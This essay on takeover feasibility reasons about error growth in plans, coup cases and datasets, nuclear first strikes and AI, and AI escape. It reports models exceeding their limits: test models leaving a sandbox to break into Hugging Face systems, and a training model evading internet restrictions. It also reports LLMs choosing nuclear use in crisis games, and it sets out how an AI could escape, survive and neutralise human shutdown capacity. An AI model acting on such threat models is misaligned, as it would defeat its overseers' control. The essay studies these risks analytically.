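The exact chance that a plan succeeds is the product of each step's chance of working, given that the earlier steps worked. In a takeover, early successes could raise or lower the chances of later steps. An AI that has deceived its overseers once has some evidence that it can do so again. But a success that people notice may put them on guard and make the next step harder.

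People assume a lot about how a plan's steps are related when they multiply ten rough estimates and conclude that a takeover is unlikely, or when they treat a 90% chance at each step as a 90% chance overall.

### Where the model fails

Societies have no single known Lyapunov exponent. Mathematicians define the exponent for infinitely small errors followed over an infinitely long time, in a system whose rules stay the same. People change their laws, habits and technology, and different errors grow at very different speeds. A mistake about a rumour may matter within an hour, while a mistake about the birth rate may take twenty years to show. In the worked example, if the doubling time could be anything from an hour to a month, the window could range from about seven hours to nearly seven months. The formula shows how the window depends on its inputs, but it can't give the length of the window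 for a coup.

The planner's understanding of the system will also contain mistakes. Boffetta and colleagues name incomplete knowledge of a system's laws as a source of unpredictability separate from errors in the starting state. Suppose the planner in the worked example measures the starting state perfectly, but its model adds a new error of 1 at the end of each day. The total error is 1 after one day, 3 after two and 7 after three. It passes 100 during the seventh day, so perfect measurement has gained the planner almost nothing.

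The results on control also weaken outside the simple cases. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, similar methods can keep a linear system near one point and keep it in check from any starting state, but in nonlinear systems these are fundamentally different problems. Auerbach, Grebogi and colleagues (1992) report that the early techniques for controlling chaos face a fundamental problem in systems with many variables, and propose a way round it that requires modelling only one or a few of them. This is encouraging for anyone trying to steer a complicated machine, but less so for anyone whose opponents are trying to defeat them.

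An attacker that predicts events accurately can still fail, since it might foresee every stage of its own defeat. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026), which discusses a simulated walking machine, similarly points out that a system can remain predictable after a fault while following the wrong path.

The formula's largest omission is that opponents adapt. It treats errors as growing passively, as they do when a ball bounces among disks, but defenders who discover a plan will act to upset it. Suppose the defenders in the worked example notice after two days, and their countermeasures make the error quadruple every day from then on. The window shrinks from 6.6 days to about 4.3. A three-day step still succeeds, ending with an error of 16 instead of 8, so a short step has the further advantage of leaving opponents little time to respond. But some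 responses cause sudden failure, which exponential growth doesn't describe. If the defenders change a password on the first morning, a plan that relied on the old one fails at once.

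## Coups: what decides them and how far plotters can correct

Political scientists have recorded hundreds of coup attempts, and their counts show how often plotters with ordinary human foresight succeed. A few well-documented cases also show how much plotters can observe and correct once they have begun, though nobody has measured how fast errors grow during a coup.

### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting chief executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, but they need one to classify cases like the Soviet coup of August 1991, whose leaders deposed President Gorbachev for only three days.

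Other researchers use different rules. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) includes only military coups and requires the plotters to stay in power for ten days. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on his own list of attempts and 300 hours of interviews with participants. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has the longest list. *The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Lehoucq, 2026) goes back furthest but covers only 18 countries.

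| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| Lehoucq | 1900–2014 | More than 320 | Slightly under half | Slightly under 50% |

Albrecht and colleagues also list a dataset by Marshall and Marshall in which the success rate is below half, at 40% of 530 attempts. The counts are not final. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions.

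These rates probably overstate the chances of someone who starts to plot. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center records 281 conspiracies that never became open attempts. Counting these as failures lowers its success rate from 54% to 41%, and including undiscovered plots would lower it further. Plotters can wait for a good moment or give up, so the attempts on record are probably more promising than the average plan.

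Coup outcomes are also partly predictable, even though the success rate is near 50%. Albrecht and colleagues separate coups by officers who already belong to the political elite from coups by officers outside it. Insiders succeeded 76.4% of the time and outsiders 29%. Someone who used only this distinction to predict that insiders would succeed and outsiders would fail would have been right about 73% of the time.

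Lehoucq's statistical model of political conditions in Latin America correctly predicts 80% of the successful coups. It also raises false alarms in countries where the president was widely expected to fall but survived. Lehoucq thinks skill and luck help decide when a plot succeeds in such a crisis. The general conditions for a coup are therefore fairly predictable, more so than whether a particular plot succeeds.

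### Whether failed plotters get another try

Countries often have several coup attempts. The 457 that Powell and Thyne counted took place in 94 states, an average of about five each. Benin, then called Dahomey, had nine in its first 15 years of independence, according to Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*. But later attempts often come from different people, so these counts are weak evidence of whether one group of plotters can try again.

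Governments have executed, imprisoned and exiled plotters whose coups failed. Yet Talking Points Memo's *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account* cites an estimate that 40% of conspirators get off relatively lightly, and many lose only their rank or job. Denver Gazette's *Finger pushing* cites Jerry Rawlings of Ghana as someone who took power after an earlier failure. He led an unsuccessful mutiny in May 1979, and a few weeks later soldiers freed him from custody and put him in power.

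A failed attempt can also make the next one harder for other plotters. After officers tried to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 1975, he cut Libya's ruling council from twelve members to five and began to fill sensitive army posts with his relatives. The leaders of a coup usually get only one try, but the army or faction they come from is more likely to get another.

### Coups as coordination games

Singh explains who wins a coup by starting with the officers who have not joined either side. They must choose without knowing who will win. Backing the loser may mean prison or death, and few officers want to start a civil war against their colleagues, so they back whichever side they expect the other officers to back. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do.

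Suppose an officer rates the penalty for joining a failed coup at 10 and the penalty for resisting a successful one at 5. If the coup has a probability p of succeeding, the expected penalty is 10(1 − p) for joining and 5p for resisting, so joining is safer when p is above two-thirds. The calculation leaves out the officer's opinion of the government, because one officer's choice hardly affects who governs. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed described their decisions in roughly this way.

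Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain, which is why they often seize a broadcasting station and announce that the whole army is behind them. If officers believe the announcement, they join, and it becomes true. The same process can work against a coup. In Singh's account of the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side spread reports that soldiers were deserting the plotters, who became so unsure of their own men that they called off an attack on the parliament.

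A small difference can decide such a contest. Suppose the first of ten garrison commanders will rebel alone, the second will join once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on. The first commander's revolt then brings in the other nine. But if the second is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, nobody follows the first and the coup fails. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain why almost identical crowds can behave very differently. No plotter could judge each commander's caution this precisely, let alone months ahead.

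A plotter who can change what all the commanders believe doesn't need to know exactly how cautious each one is. If a broadcast convinces them that four have already joined, the five least cautious will join, the sixth will follow because five have, and the rest will follow in turn. The same broadcast would work on many different sets of commanders. But the government may also have a broadcasting station, which it could use to counter the plotter's message.

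On this account, a long-range forecast of a coup's outcome would be very hard to make and of little use, because the expectations that decide the outcome form within a few hours. Plotters gain more from knowing what officers believe during the coup, and being able to change those beliefs within an hour, than from a forecast made months earlier. But because each officer's belief affects the others', a setback can also spread quickly. If plotters take a day to respond, everyone may already have chosen a side.

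### Strength, grievance and ideology

The older view, which Orbach associates with Edward Luttwak, is that a coup resembles a battle. Luttwak's handbook on coups emphasizes secrecy, speed and tactical skill. Singh replies that both sides want to rule the country intact, so the losers usually surrender or flee instead of fighting to the end. He attributes the success of senior officers to their contacts and influence, which help them convince others that the outcome is settled. But senior officers usually command more troops as well, so their higher success rate doesn't show which view is right.

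Loyalty may matter more than Singh allows. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites one of his own cases, a coup that collapsed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. The officers don't seem to have waited to see which side was winning.

Grievances explain why people plot better than they explain whether the coup succeeds, and they may not explain the plotting well either. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh describes plotters who convincingly told him that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic. He later learned that they had begun plotting, or at least considering it, years earlier, when the situation was very different. Public opinion can also mislead forecasters. In Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, the reviewer had argued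 that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because polls showed overwhelming opposition to military rule, but called this reasoning "totally wrong" after hearing from Singh.

Orbach accepts much of Singh's account but thinks it neglects ideology. In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power. Both they and their opponents assumed that the army would not join the coup while Hitler lived, and the plotters lost support once the radio announced that he had survived. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers occupied central Tokyo. Some generals seemed ready to back them until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, and few officers could defy a ruler they considered divine.

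These cases are compatible with treating a coup as a coordination game, because officers could use shared beliefs about Hitler or the emperor to predict what the others would do. They also suggest that some of the most important facts about a coup stay the same for years. The German plotters knew well in advance that Hitler had to die. They could not foresee that he would survive the bomb, and when he did, they had no second bomb and little time.

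Plotters can also carry out much of their plan and still lose to a response they failed to prevent. In Turkey in 2016, they occupied a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded their tanks. In Benin in December 2025, plotters captured the national television station and took the two most senior army officers hostage. Nigeria then sent fighter jets and west African states sent troops. Modern Ghana suggests that this convinced any officers still undecided that the government would win.

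### Chile, 11 September 1973

The coup against President Salvador Allende took less than a day, but the plotters had months to prepare and an earlier failure to learn from. On 29 June, a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace in Santiago and gave up within hours, after the army's commander, Carlos Prats, led loyal troops against the regiment. Prats resigned in August after losing the support of many of his generals. His successor, Augusto Pinochet, committed to the plot only about two days before the coup began.

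| Time (approximate) | Event | From the plotters' side |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 a.m. | The navy seizes the port of Valparaíso | Planned |
| 8:40 | A radio broadcast in the name of the army, navy, air force and national police demands Allende's resignation | Planned |
| Soon after 9 | Allende gives a farewell speech on a station that is still on the air | Unexpected, since the air force had set out to silence such stations |
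| Mid-morning | Allende refuses to resign or accept a flight out of the country | Observed, and followed by more pressure |
| 11 | The deadline for an air attack passes while women leave the palace | Adjusted |
| Shortly before noon | Jets bomb the palace, and one hits an air force hospital by mistake | Planned, except for the hospital |
| 2 p.m. | Soldiers take the palace and find that Allende has killed himself | Unexpected |

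The commanders were at separate posts around the city, and recordings of their radio conversations survive. All morning they exchanged reports, argued about Allende's offers to negotiate, and changed their orders. This was closed-loop control, even though calling off the coup would have put them in serious danger.

The first broadcast fits Singh's account closely. Two of the four commanders it named had pushed aside superiors who were still loyal to Allende, so the unity it announced was partly invented. But the plotters also had tanks and jets, while only a few dozen people remained to defend the palace. Their advantage was so large that a missed radio station and a late air attack made no difference to who won. The case therefore also supports the emphasis on military strength, and it doesn't show whether that strength mattered more than the appearance of unity.

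### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol was already South Korea's president when he declared martial law. This was a self-coup, in which a leader tries to seize powers beyond those the constitution allows. Powell and Thyne leave such cases out of their data, but Yoon still needed soldiers and police to obey him. Prosecutors traced his discussions of martial law with senior officers to at least March 2024.

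| Time (approximate) | Event | From Yoon's side |
|---|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on live television | Planned |
| 10:50 | Police close the gates of the National Assembly | Planned |
| 11:05 | Police let members in again for about half an hour, while a crowd gathers outside | Unexpected |
| 11:50 | Special forces land by helicopter, after officers controlling the airspace over Seoul had delayed them | Planned, but late |
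| 12:30 a.m. | Soldiers break windows to enter the building, and staff block the corridors with furniture | Adjusted, against resistance |
| 1:01 | All 190 members present vote to end martial law | The outcome Yoon needed to prevent |
| From 1:10 | Soldiers begin to leave the building | Plan failing |
| 4:27 | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law | Abandoned |

Yoon's main difficulty was easy to foresee. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, and opposition parties held 192 seats. He had to prevent 151 members from voting to lift martial law for as long as he wanted it to last. The Assembly voted to lift it just over two and a half hours after he announced it, with 18 members of his own party voting in favor.

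Yoon could also see that his plan was failing, but he couldn't get people to do what was necessary to correct it. Members filmed themselves climbing the Assembly's fence, and television showed the soldiers arriving. The commander of the special forces testified that Yoon phoned during the night and told him to drag the members out. Yoon denied this, and the commander did not remove them. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

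Protests continued after that night, and OpEdNews' *The Coup This Time* (2026) describes them growing to a million people before Yoon's impeachment and arrest. With better foresight, he might not have tried, but the soldiers would have been no more willing. His failure and the coup in Chile both depended heavily on whether armed people would obey on the day, not on predicting a long chain of small events. AI might remove that uncertainty about obedience.

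### If AI replaced the soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They focus mainly on people who use AI, not on an AI acting for itself. Until now, anyone who seized a country has needed many others to cooperate, and they could refuse.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways around this. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The leaders of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that armies later use. Or a few people could have sole access to AI with superhuman skill in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and use it to gain power until a coup became possible.

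If Yoon had commanded machines loyal only to him, they would have carried out his orders fully. It would matter much less what each expected the others to do, because a system trained to obey one person has no reason to wait for the rest. All ten commanders in the earlier example would behave like the first. There would also be fewer conspirators who might leak the plot, and no need for a broadcast to win over undecided soldiers.

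The plotter would still have to know whether the machines were loyal, and an order to attack a parliament might be unlike anything they had done before. Someone else could have hidden a different loyalty in them. If every army unit ran the same AI model, they might also share a fault that made them all refuse at once, and having many units would not protect the plotter against this. Human units aren't independent either, since officers watch one another, so the difference is one of degree.

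Replacing the army with obedient soldiers would also not remove uncertainty about what people outside it would do. Foreign governments could intervene, as Benin's neighbours did, and citizens could refuse to work for the new rulers. A leader the plotters meant to capture could escape or find an unexpected way to speak to the public. Better intelligence could reduce these uncertainties, and a large enough force could make some of them unimportant.

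Much of the risk would move to the period before the coup. A plotter would have to get the machines into service without alarming anyone who could stop it, and as long as humans held important posts, their loyalty would still matter. This would be slow and provide plenty of feedback, but it would also give other people time to act. Davidson and colleagues propose that, in that time, developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outside experts could check them for hidden loyalties, and governments could buy the systems they rely on from several independent companies.

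If an army bought its AI systems from several companies, part of the coordination problem would return, because a plotter who controlled one company's systems could not count on the others to cooperate. An AI that wanted power for itself would face the same obstacle. If copies of it already ran most of an army, it would have no undecided officers to win over. Until then, it would have to persuade or deceive human officers, and its coup could fail for the same reasons as one led by humans.

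## First strikes: what an attacker must know in advance

A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. It is the clearest example of a one-try step, because retaliation may destroy an attacker that fails before it can try again. The attacker also cannot call back a ballistic missile after launch, whereas the plotters in Santiago could hold back their jets while women left the palace.

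### First and second strikes

A second strike is a country's retaliation after it has absorbed a nuclear attack. Nuclear powers work hard to protect the weapons they would need for one. The United States keeps missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and also has bombers. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Nuclear deterrence depends on enough of these weapons surviving a first strike to make launching one suicidal.

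In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways an attacker could defeat a second strike. The attacker could destroy every enemy weapon at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", cut the communications leaders use to order retaliation, or shoot down the missiles fired in return. Destroying most of the weapons is not enough, because a single surviving submarine could leave the attacker's cities in ruins. Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

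### How close to perfect the attack must be

Suppose the enemy's weapons are at 200 sites, and the attack has a 99% chance of destroying each site, independently of the others. On average two sites survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
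| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

An attacker that wanted a 90% chance of leaving nothing would need about a 99.95% chance against each target.

The attacker could try to improve its odds by using more warheads. If one warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a target, two should have a 99% chance and three 99.9%, provided they fail independently, which they often won't. Milton Leitenberg's 2026 study of American nuclear forces for CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, lists bias and fratricide among the obstacles to a disarming strike. Bias is an error that throws many warheads off in the same direction, so the second misses just as the first did. Fratricide occurs when the explosion of one warhead destroys or deflects the next. Extra warheads are also of little use against a submarine that the attacker can't find.

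Shared causes of failure would change these odds, as they do for a plan with several steps. If the entire 1% risk came from one fault affecting every target, the attack would destroy all the targets 99% of the time. But attacks on silos, submarines and trucks fail for different reasons, so an attacker could not count on the risk being shared in this way.

Mobile launchers show what kind of foresight the attacker needs. A land-based missile takes just under half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. In 30 minutes, a launcher truck driving at 60 km/h could reach anywhere within 30 km, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the attacker could still adjust its aim ten minutes before impact, the area would shrink to about 310 square kilometres, a ninth of the size. If the truck drove twice as fast, the area would be four times as large. The area grows with the square of the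 time, much more slowly than errors grow in a chaotic system. The attacker's difficulty is having to know a great many things at the same moment rather than having to see far ahead.

Human reactions matter even in that half-hour. Leaders who believe a warning of incoming missiles can launch their own before the attack arrives, so that it hits empty silos. The attacker has to judge beforehand whether the leaders will believe the warning, and can't correct the plan if they do.

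### Lieber and Press's model

*The End of MAD?*, by the political scientists Lieber and Press (2006), is the best-known public estimate of whether a disarming strike could work. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Lieber and Press modelled an American surprise attack on Russia with the unclassified formulas that analysts had used throughout the Cold War to show that such an attack would fail. They found that the attack now had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and long-range missile.

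Russia's forces had shrunk and decayed since the Cold War, while American missiles had become more accurate. In a shorter version for a general audience, *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), Lieber and Press report that the result held if American weapons were 20% less accurate than assumed, or only 70% reliable, or if Russian silos were 50% harder to destroy. The most important assumption was surprise. Russian submarines then spent most of their time in port and mobile missiles rarely left their bases, so an attacker would know where to aim. Lieber and Press thought an attack would probably fail if Russian forces were already on alert, so a few days of tension could remove the American advantage.

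According to Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, Russian commentators rejected both the logic and the method, and many were more interested in why the article had appeared. Lantis, Sauer and colleagues (2007), in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*, questioned what the result would mean even if it was right. Sauer argued that one accurate weapon that the enemy can't destroy is enough to deter, because no American interest at stake in a foreseeable dispute would be worth losing a major city. Lantis pointed out that overwhelming American nuclear superiority over Iran and North Korea hadn't stopped either country's nuclear programme.

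Sauer's objection is more damaging for anyone planning an attack. A model can account for known failure rates, but a leader also has to worry about whatever the model leaves out, and a "good chance" of total success implies some chance of losing cities. The balance has also shifted since 2006, because China has added several hundred nuclear weapons to the 80 to 130 that Sauer credited it with.

### June 1967 and Pearl Harbor

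No country has launched a surprise nuclear attack on an enemy that could respond in kind, so conventional surprise attacks provide better evidence. On 5 June 1967, Israel sent almost all its combat aircraft against Egypt's airfields and kept only about a dozen for its own defence. The attacking aircraft arrived after the Egyptian dawn patrols had landed, while many officers were still on their way to work. Within a few hours they had destroyed about 300 aircraft, most of them on the ground. Israel controlled the air from then on and won the war in six days.

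Israeli pilots had practised for years against targets whose positions they knew. Ground crews could refuel and rearm a returning plane in about ten minutes, so commanders could send later waves against whatever the first had missed. A 90% success rate, hopeless in the nuclear example, would have been enough, because 20 surviving Egyptian bombers could not have destroyed Israel. Israel was also lucky. A Jordanian radar station detected the planes and sent a warning, but the Egyptians had just changed their codes and couldn't read it.

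Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 was almost as successful on the day. About 350 aircraft from six carriers sank or damaged all eight American battleships in the harbour, and Japan lost only 29 planes. Japan aimed to keep the US Pacific Fleet out of the way while it conquered south-east Asia, and then to hold out until the Americans agreed to a settlement. The first part worked for about six months. But the fleet's aircraft carriers were elsewhere that morning, as the Japanese commander knew from a spy's report before he attacked. Six of the battleships later returned to service, and the attack united a divided American public behind a war that ended with Japan's surrender.

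Japan and Israel both predicted the immediate effects of their strikes well. They had to know where ships and planes would be on a particular morning, and they could check this until shortly before they attacked. Israel then needed a few days of freedom in the air, which its army could use at once, while Japan needed the United States to give up over several years of a war that Japan had started by killing more than 2,000 Americans.

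A planner could see the danger of Japan's defeat, though, without tracing a chaotic chain of events, so the limits of long-range prediction aren't to blame for it. The American economy was several times larger than Japan's, and Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack, had warned his government that he could promise success for only six months or a year. A more intelligent attacker might have weighed those facts better and decided not to attack, or looked for a different plan.

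Israel's victory also had consequences that its planners could hardly have predicted, including a surprise attack by Egypt and Syria six years later. Winter-Levy notes that the United States lost its wars in Vietnam and against the Taliban despite overwhelming technological superiority. An attacker with superior weapons may win the first day without being able to determine what people do afterwards.

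### Whether AI makes disarming strikes feasible

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, an early RAND Corporation study from 2018, Geist and Lohn considered how AI might affect nuclear deterrence by 2040. According to a summary published that year, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*, they thought AI-controlled doomsday machines were unlikely and worried more that AI would encourage people to take potentially apocalyptic risks. If better sensors and analysis seemed to expose its submarines and mobile missiles, a country might fear losing its second strike and act rashly, even if its enemy couldn't find them.

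Much of the later debate is about whether an attacker could find mobile launchers and submarines. Winter-Levy sets out the case that AI could help before arguing against it. Satellites and listening posts probably already collect more data on mobile launchers than analysts can read, and machine learning is well suited to finding patterns in such data. A system that narrowed the search area would also reduce the number of warheads an attacker needed. For submarines, AI might combine sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images of faint wakes on the surface.

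But seawater blocks almost all radar, the oceans are enormous and getting noisier, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided underwater. Defenders can respond cheaply by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, hanging netting over roads, or building decoy trucks. Edward Geist, who co-wrote RAND's 2018 study, has since argued that AI may help the side that hides more than the side that searches. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

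Pimpale (2026) makes the most direct case for feasibility in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a large enough lead in AI could make a first strike possible. In a companion piece, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he accepts that even a well-executed attack would probably miss some weapons and relies on missile defence to stop them. In effect, this gives the attacker a chance to correct its mistakes. If each survivor in the earlier example had one missile with one warhead, and the defence stopped nine in ten warheads, the chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 13% to 82%.

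Present defences fall far short of this. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit, so on average they would stop about 24 warheads. If a submarine carrying 200 warheads survived the first strike, about 176 would get through. He suggests that AI could lower costs enough to put about 100,000 interceptors in space and thousands more on the ground. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that this would be enough, because decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors and a country could send its weapons by sea or smuggle them in. Building such a system would also take years, and the countries it threatened would see it being built.

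They see cyberattacks on command networks as harder to assess. An attack that delayed the order to retaliate might give the attacker time to destroy more weapons. But some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed. The attacker also can't test its software on the real network, since the test might look like the start of a war. It has to use a simulation, whose accuracy depends on how much the attacker knows about a system that the enemy keeps secret.

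This lack of testing affects the whole plan. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe the AI, which might be right but unable to prove it, and then whether to launch hundreds of warheads on that basis.

One weak point in this reassuring picture is that strategists disagree about whether an attack must be perfect. One school holds that destroying 90% of an arsenal is pointless because the remaining 10% would devastate the attacker. The other, which has long influenced American policy, sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. A leader who holds the second view might attack at much worse odds than the table suggests he should accept.

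The other weak point is speed, because defenders need time to respond and AI might advance faster than they can. Winter-Levy gives a partial precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to destroy them all. A breakthrough in analysing data that a country already collects would be particularly dangerous because its rivals might not notice. Governments and armies would still need to test a new capability and decide to trust it, but nobody knows how long that would take. Fearful defenders might let junior officers launch missiles, or might drive their trucks faster, and either would raise the risk of an accident.

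Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect countries to act before a rival gets that far. They describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each major power holds back from destabilizing AI projects because others could sabotage them, for instance by cyberattack. Sabotage is much less demanding than a disarming strike because it doesn't have to be perfect, and a saboteur who fails can usually try again while the project is still unfinished. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that developers will make their projects very resistant to sabotage. Countries would then have only the threat of a missile attack to deter their rivals, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

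### Crisis simulations with AI models

AI could also affect nuclear war by advising the people who decide. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action that could differ from it. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

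At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose to make a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare, occurring only three times. Two of these were accidents that pushed GPT-5.2 beyond an already extreme choice. Gemini chose the third deliberately, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. According to the briefing for that scenario, the enemy was about to attack, and whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. The models were therefore given as fact what a real attacker would find hardest to know.

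The forecasts are more relevant to one-try steps. The models usually predicted each other fairly well from past behaviour, but their predictions became unreliable when a deadline made defeat final. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost all of them against other models, yet it won 75% of its games with deadlines. In one, Gemini predicted on the last turn that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces, but it chose a nuclear campaign. Twenty-one games are too few to establish exact rates, but an attacker relying on an opponent's record would face the same problem, because a first strike puts the opponent in a situation it has never faced.

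In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) ruled out a second strike by giving the opponent no nuclear weapons. The nine models advising the other country were told that a launch was guaranteed to win. Even when that country was already winning comfortably, four of the models recommended a launch in every English run, while Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs.

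Models were far more cautious in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 76 expert-written crisis scenarios involving real countries. Each of the eight models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, though they threatened to use them much more often. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

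The rules probably explain part of the contrast. Payne's and Touchent's games had winners, and Touchent wrote in the instructions that the leadership expected to win, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked only for a recommended action. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could find a submarine or plan an attack, and developers have since released stronger models. The results do suggest that a government can't assume its AI adviser will be cautious, and that a leader who wanted a particular answer might get it by asking again.

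### If the attacker is an AI

An AI acting for itself would have different things to lose. Data centres need people to keep the electricity on, replace broken parts and make new chips. A nuclear war could destroy the power stations and factories an AI relied on, even if nobody knew it was involved and every missile was aimed at something else. An AI in this position would have a strong reason to avoid a nuclear exchange, whatever it thought of its chances of success.

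Deterrence might still work poorly against an AI. A submarine commander can retaliate against a country, but an AI may be running in several countries at once, including the commander's own. Winter-Levy says that what counts as unacceptable damage depends on the leaders and the stakes, and nobody knows how much damage an AI would accept. One that cared only about a distant goal might accept losses that no government would, as long as a copy survived with enough machinery to rebuild.

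An AI's target would also differ from a state's, because the AI would need to take away people's ability to shut it down. It might be able to do this while leaving most weapons and most people untouched. But any nuclear weapons still in human hands would seriously threaten it, because a warhead exploding high in the atmosphere can disable electronics over a wide area. To be safe from them, the AI would need either a first strike as close to perfect as a state's would have to be, or control of the command networks. Testing ways into those networks would be no safer for an AI than for a state.

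It could avoid some of these problems by waiting, as the AI in *AI 2027* does, until machines could supply and repair themselves. That would take enough factories and robots for satellites to see, so other countries would have time to respond, unless they were busy building the same things.

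## Escapes and other attempts that may be repeated after failure

A failed first strike may bring retaliation that destroys the attacker, but a failed escape can end much more quietly, perhaps with an error message. The AI may then be able to try something else an hour later, learning from each result.

### Leaving, surviving and gaining power

An AI escapes when it starts running outside its developer's control. It might copy its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, onto computers the developer can't switch off. It could also escape by running unmonitored on the developer's own machines.

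A copy that escapes still has to survive. A large model needs many expensive chips, which somebody has to pay for and supply with electricity, and their owner may notice an unexpected user. Even a copy that survives for years may spend them hiding and achieve little. To threaten people's control, it also has to gain power while competing with newer models that may have far more computers.

Leaving can be quick and depends mostly on software, but it may be hard to repeat once someone has noticed. Survival allows more correction, because if one owner deletes a copy, other copies can keep running elsewhere and avoid the same mistake. Gaining power takes longest and provides the most feedback. If an escape includes a step that can be tried only once, it is probably the departure, where chaos matters little.

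### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

OpenAI had two serious incidents of this general kind in 2026. In July, several models it was testing gained internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models lacked the usual safety guardrails because OpenAI had meant them to stay in a sandbox, an isolated software environment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

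On 20 September, a research model in training got past OpenAI's restrictions, gained limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the model was working on a search task and its search tool had returned nothing useful. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October.

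In the September incident, the model had a connection to the outside but had not fully escaped, because it was still running on OpenAI's computers, where staff could shut it down. By OpenAI's account, it was also trying to finish a task, not to gain power. The incident therefore reveals little about whether an AI could survive on its own, but it does show what can happen after a developer catches one. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, which made the failure final for it, while the interruption for the company's other top models lasted 11 days.

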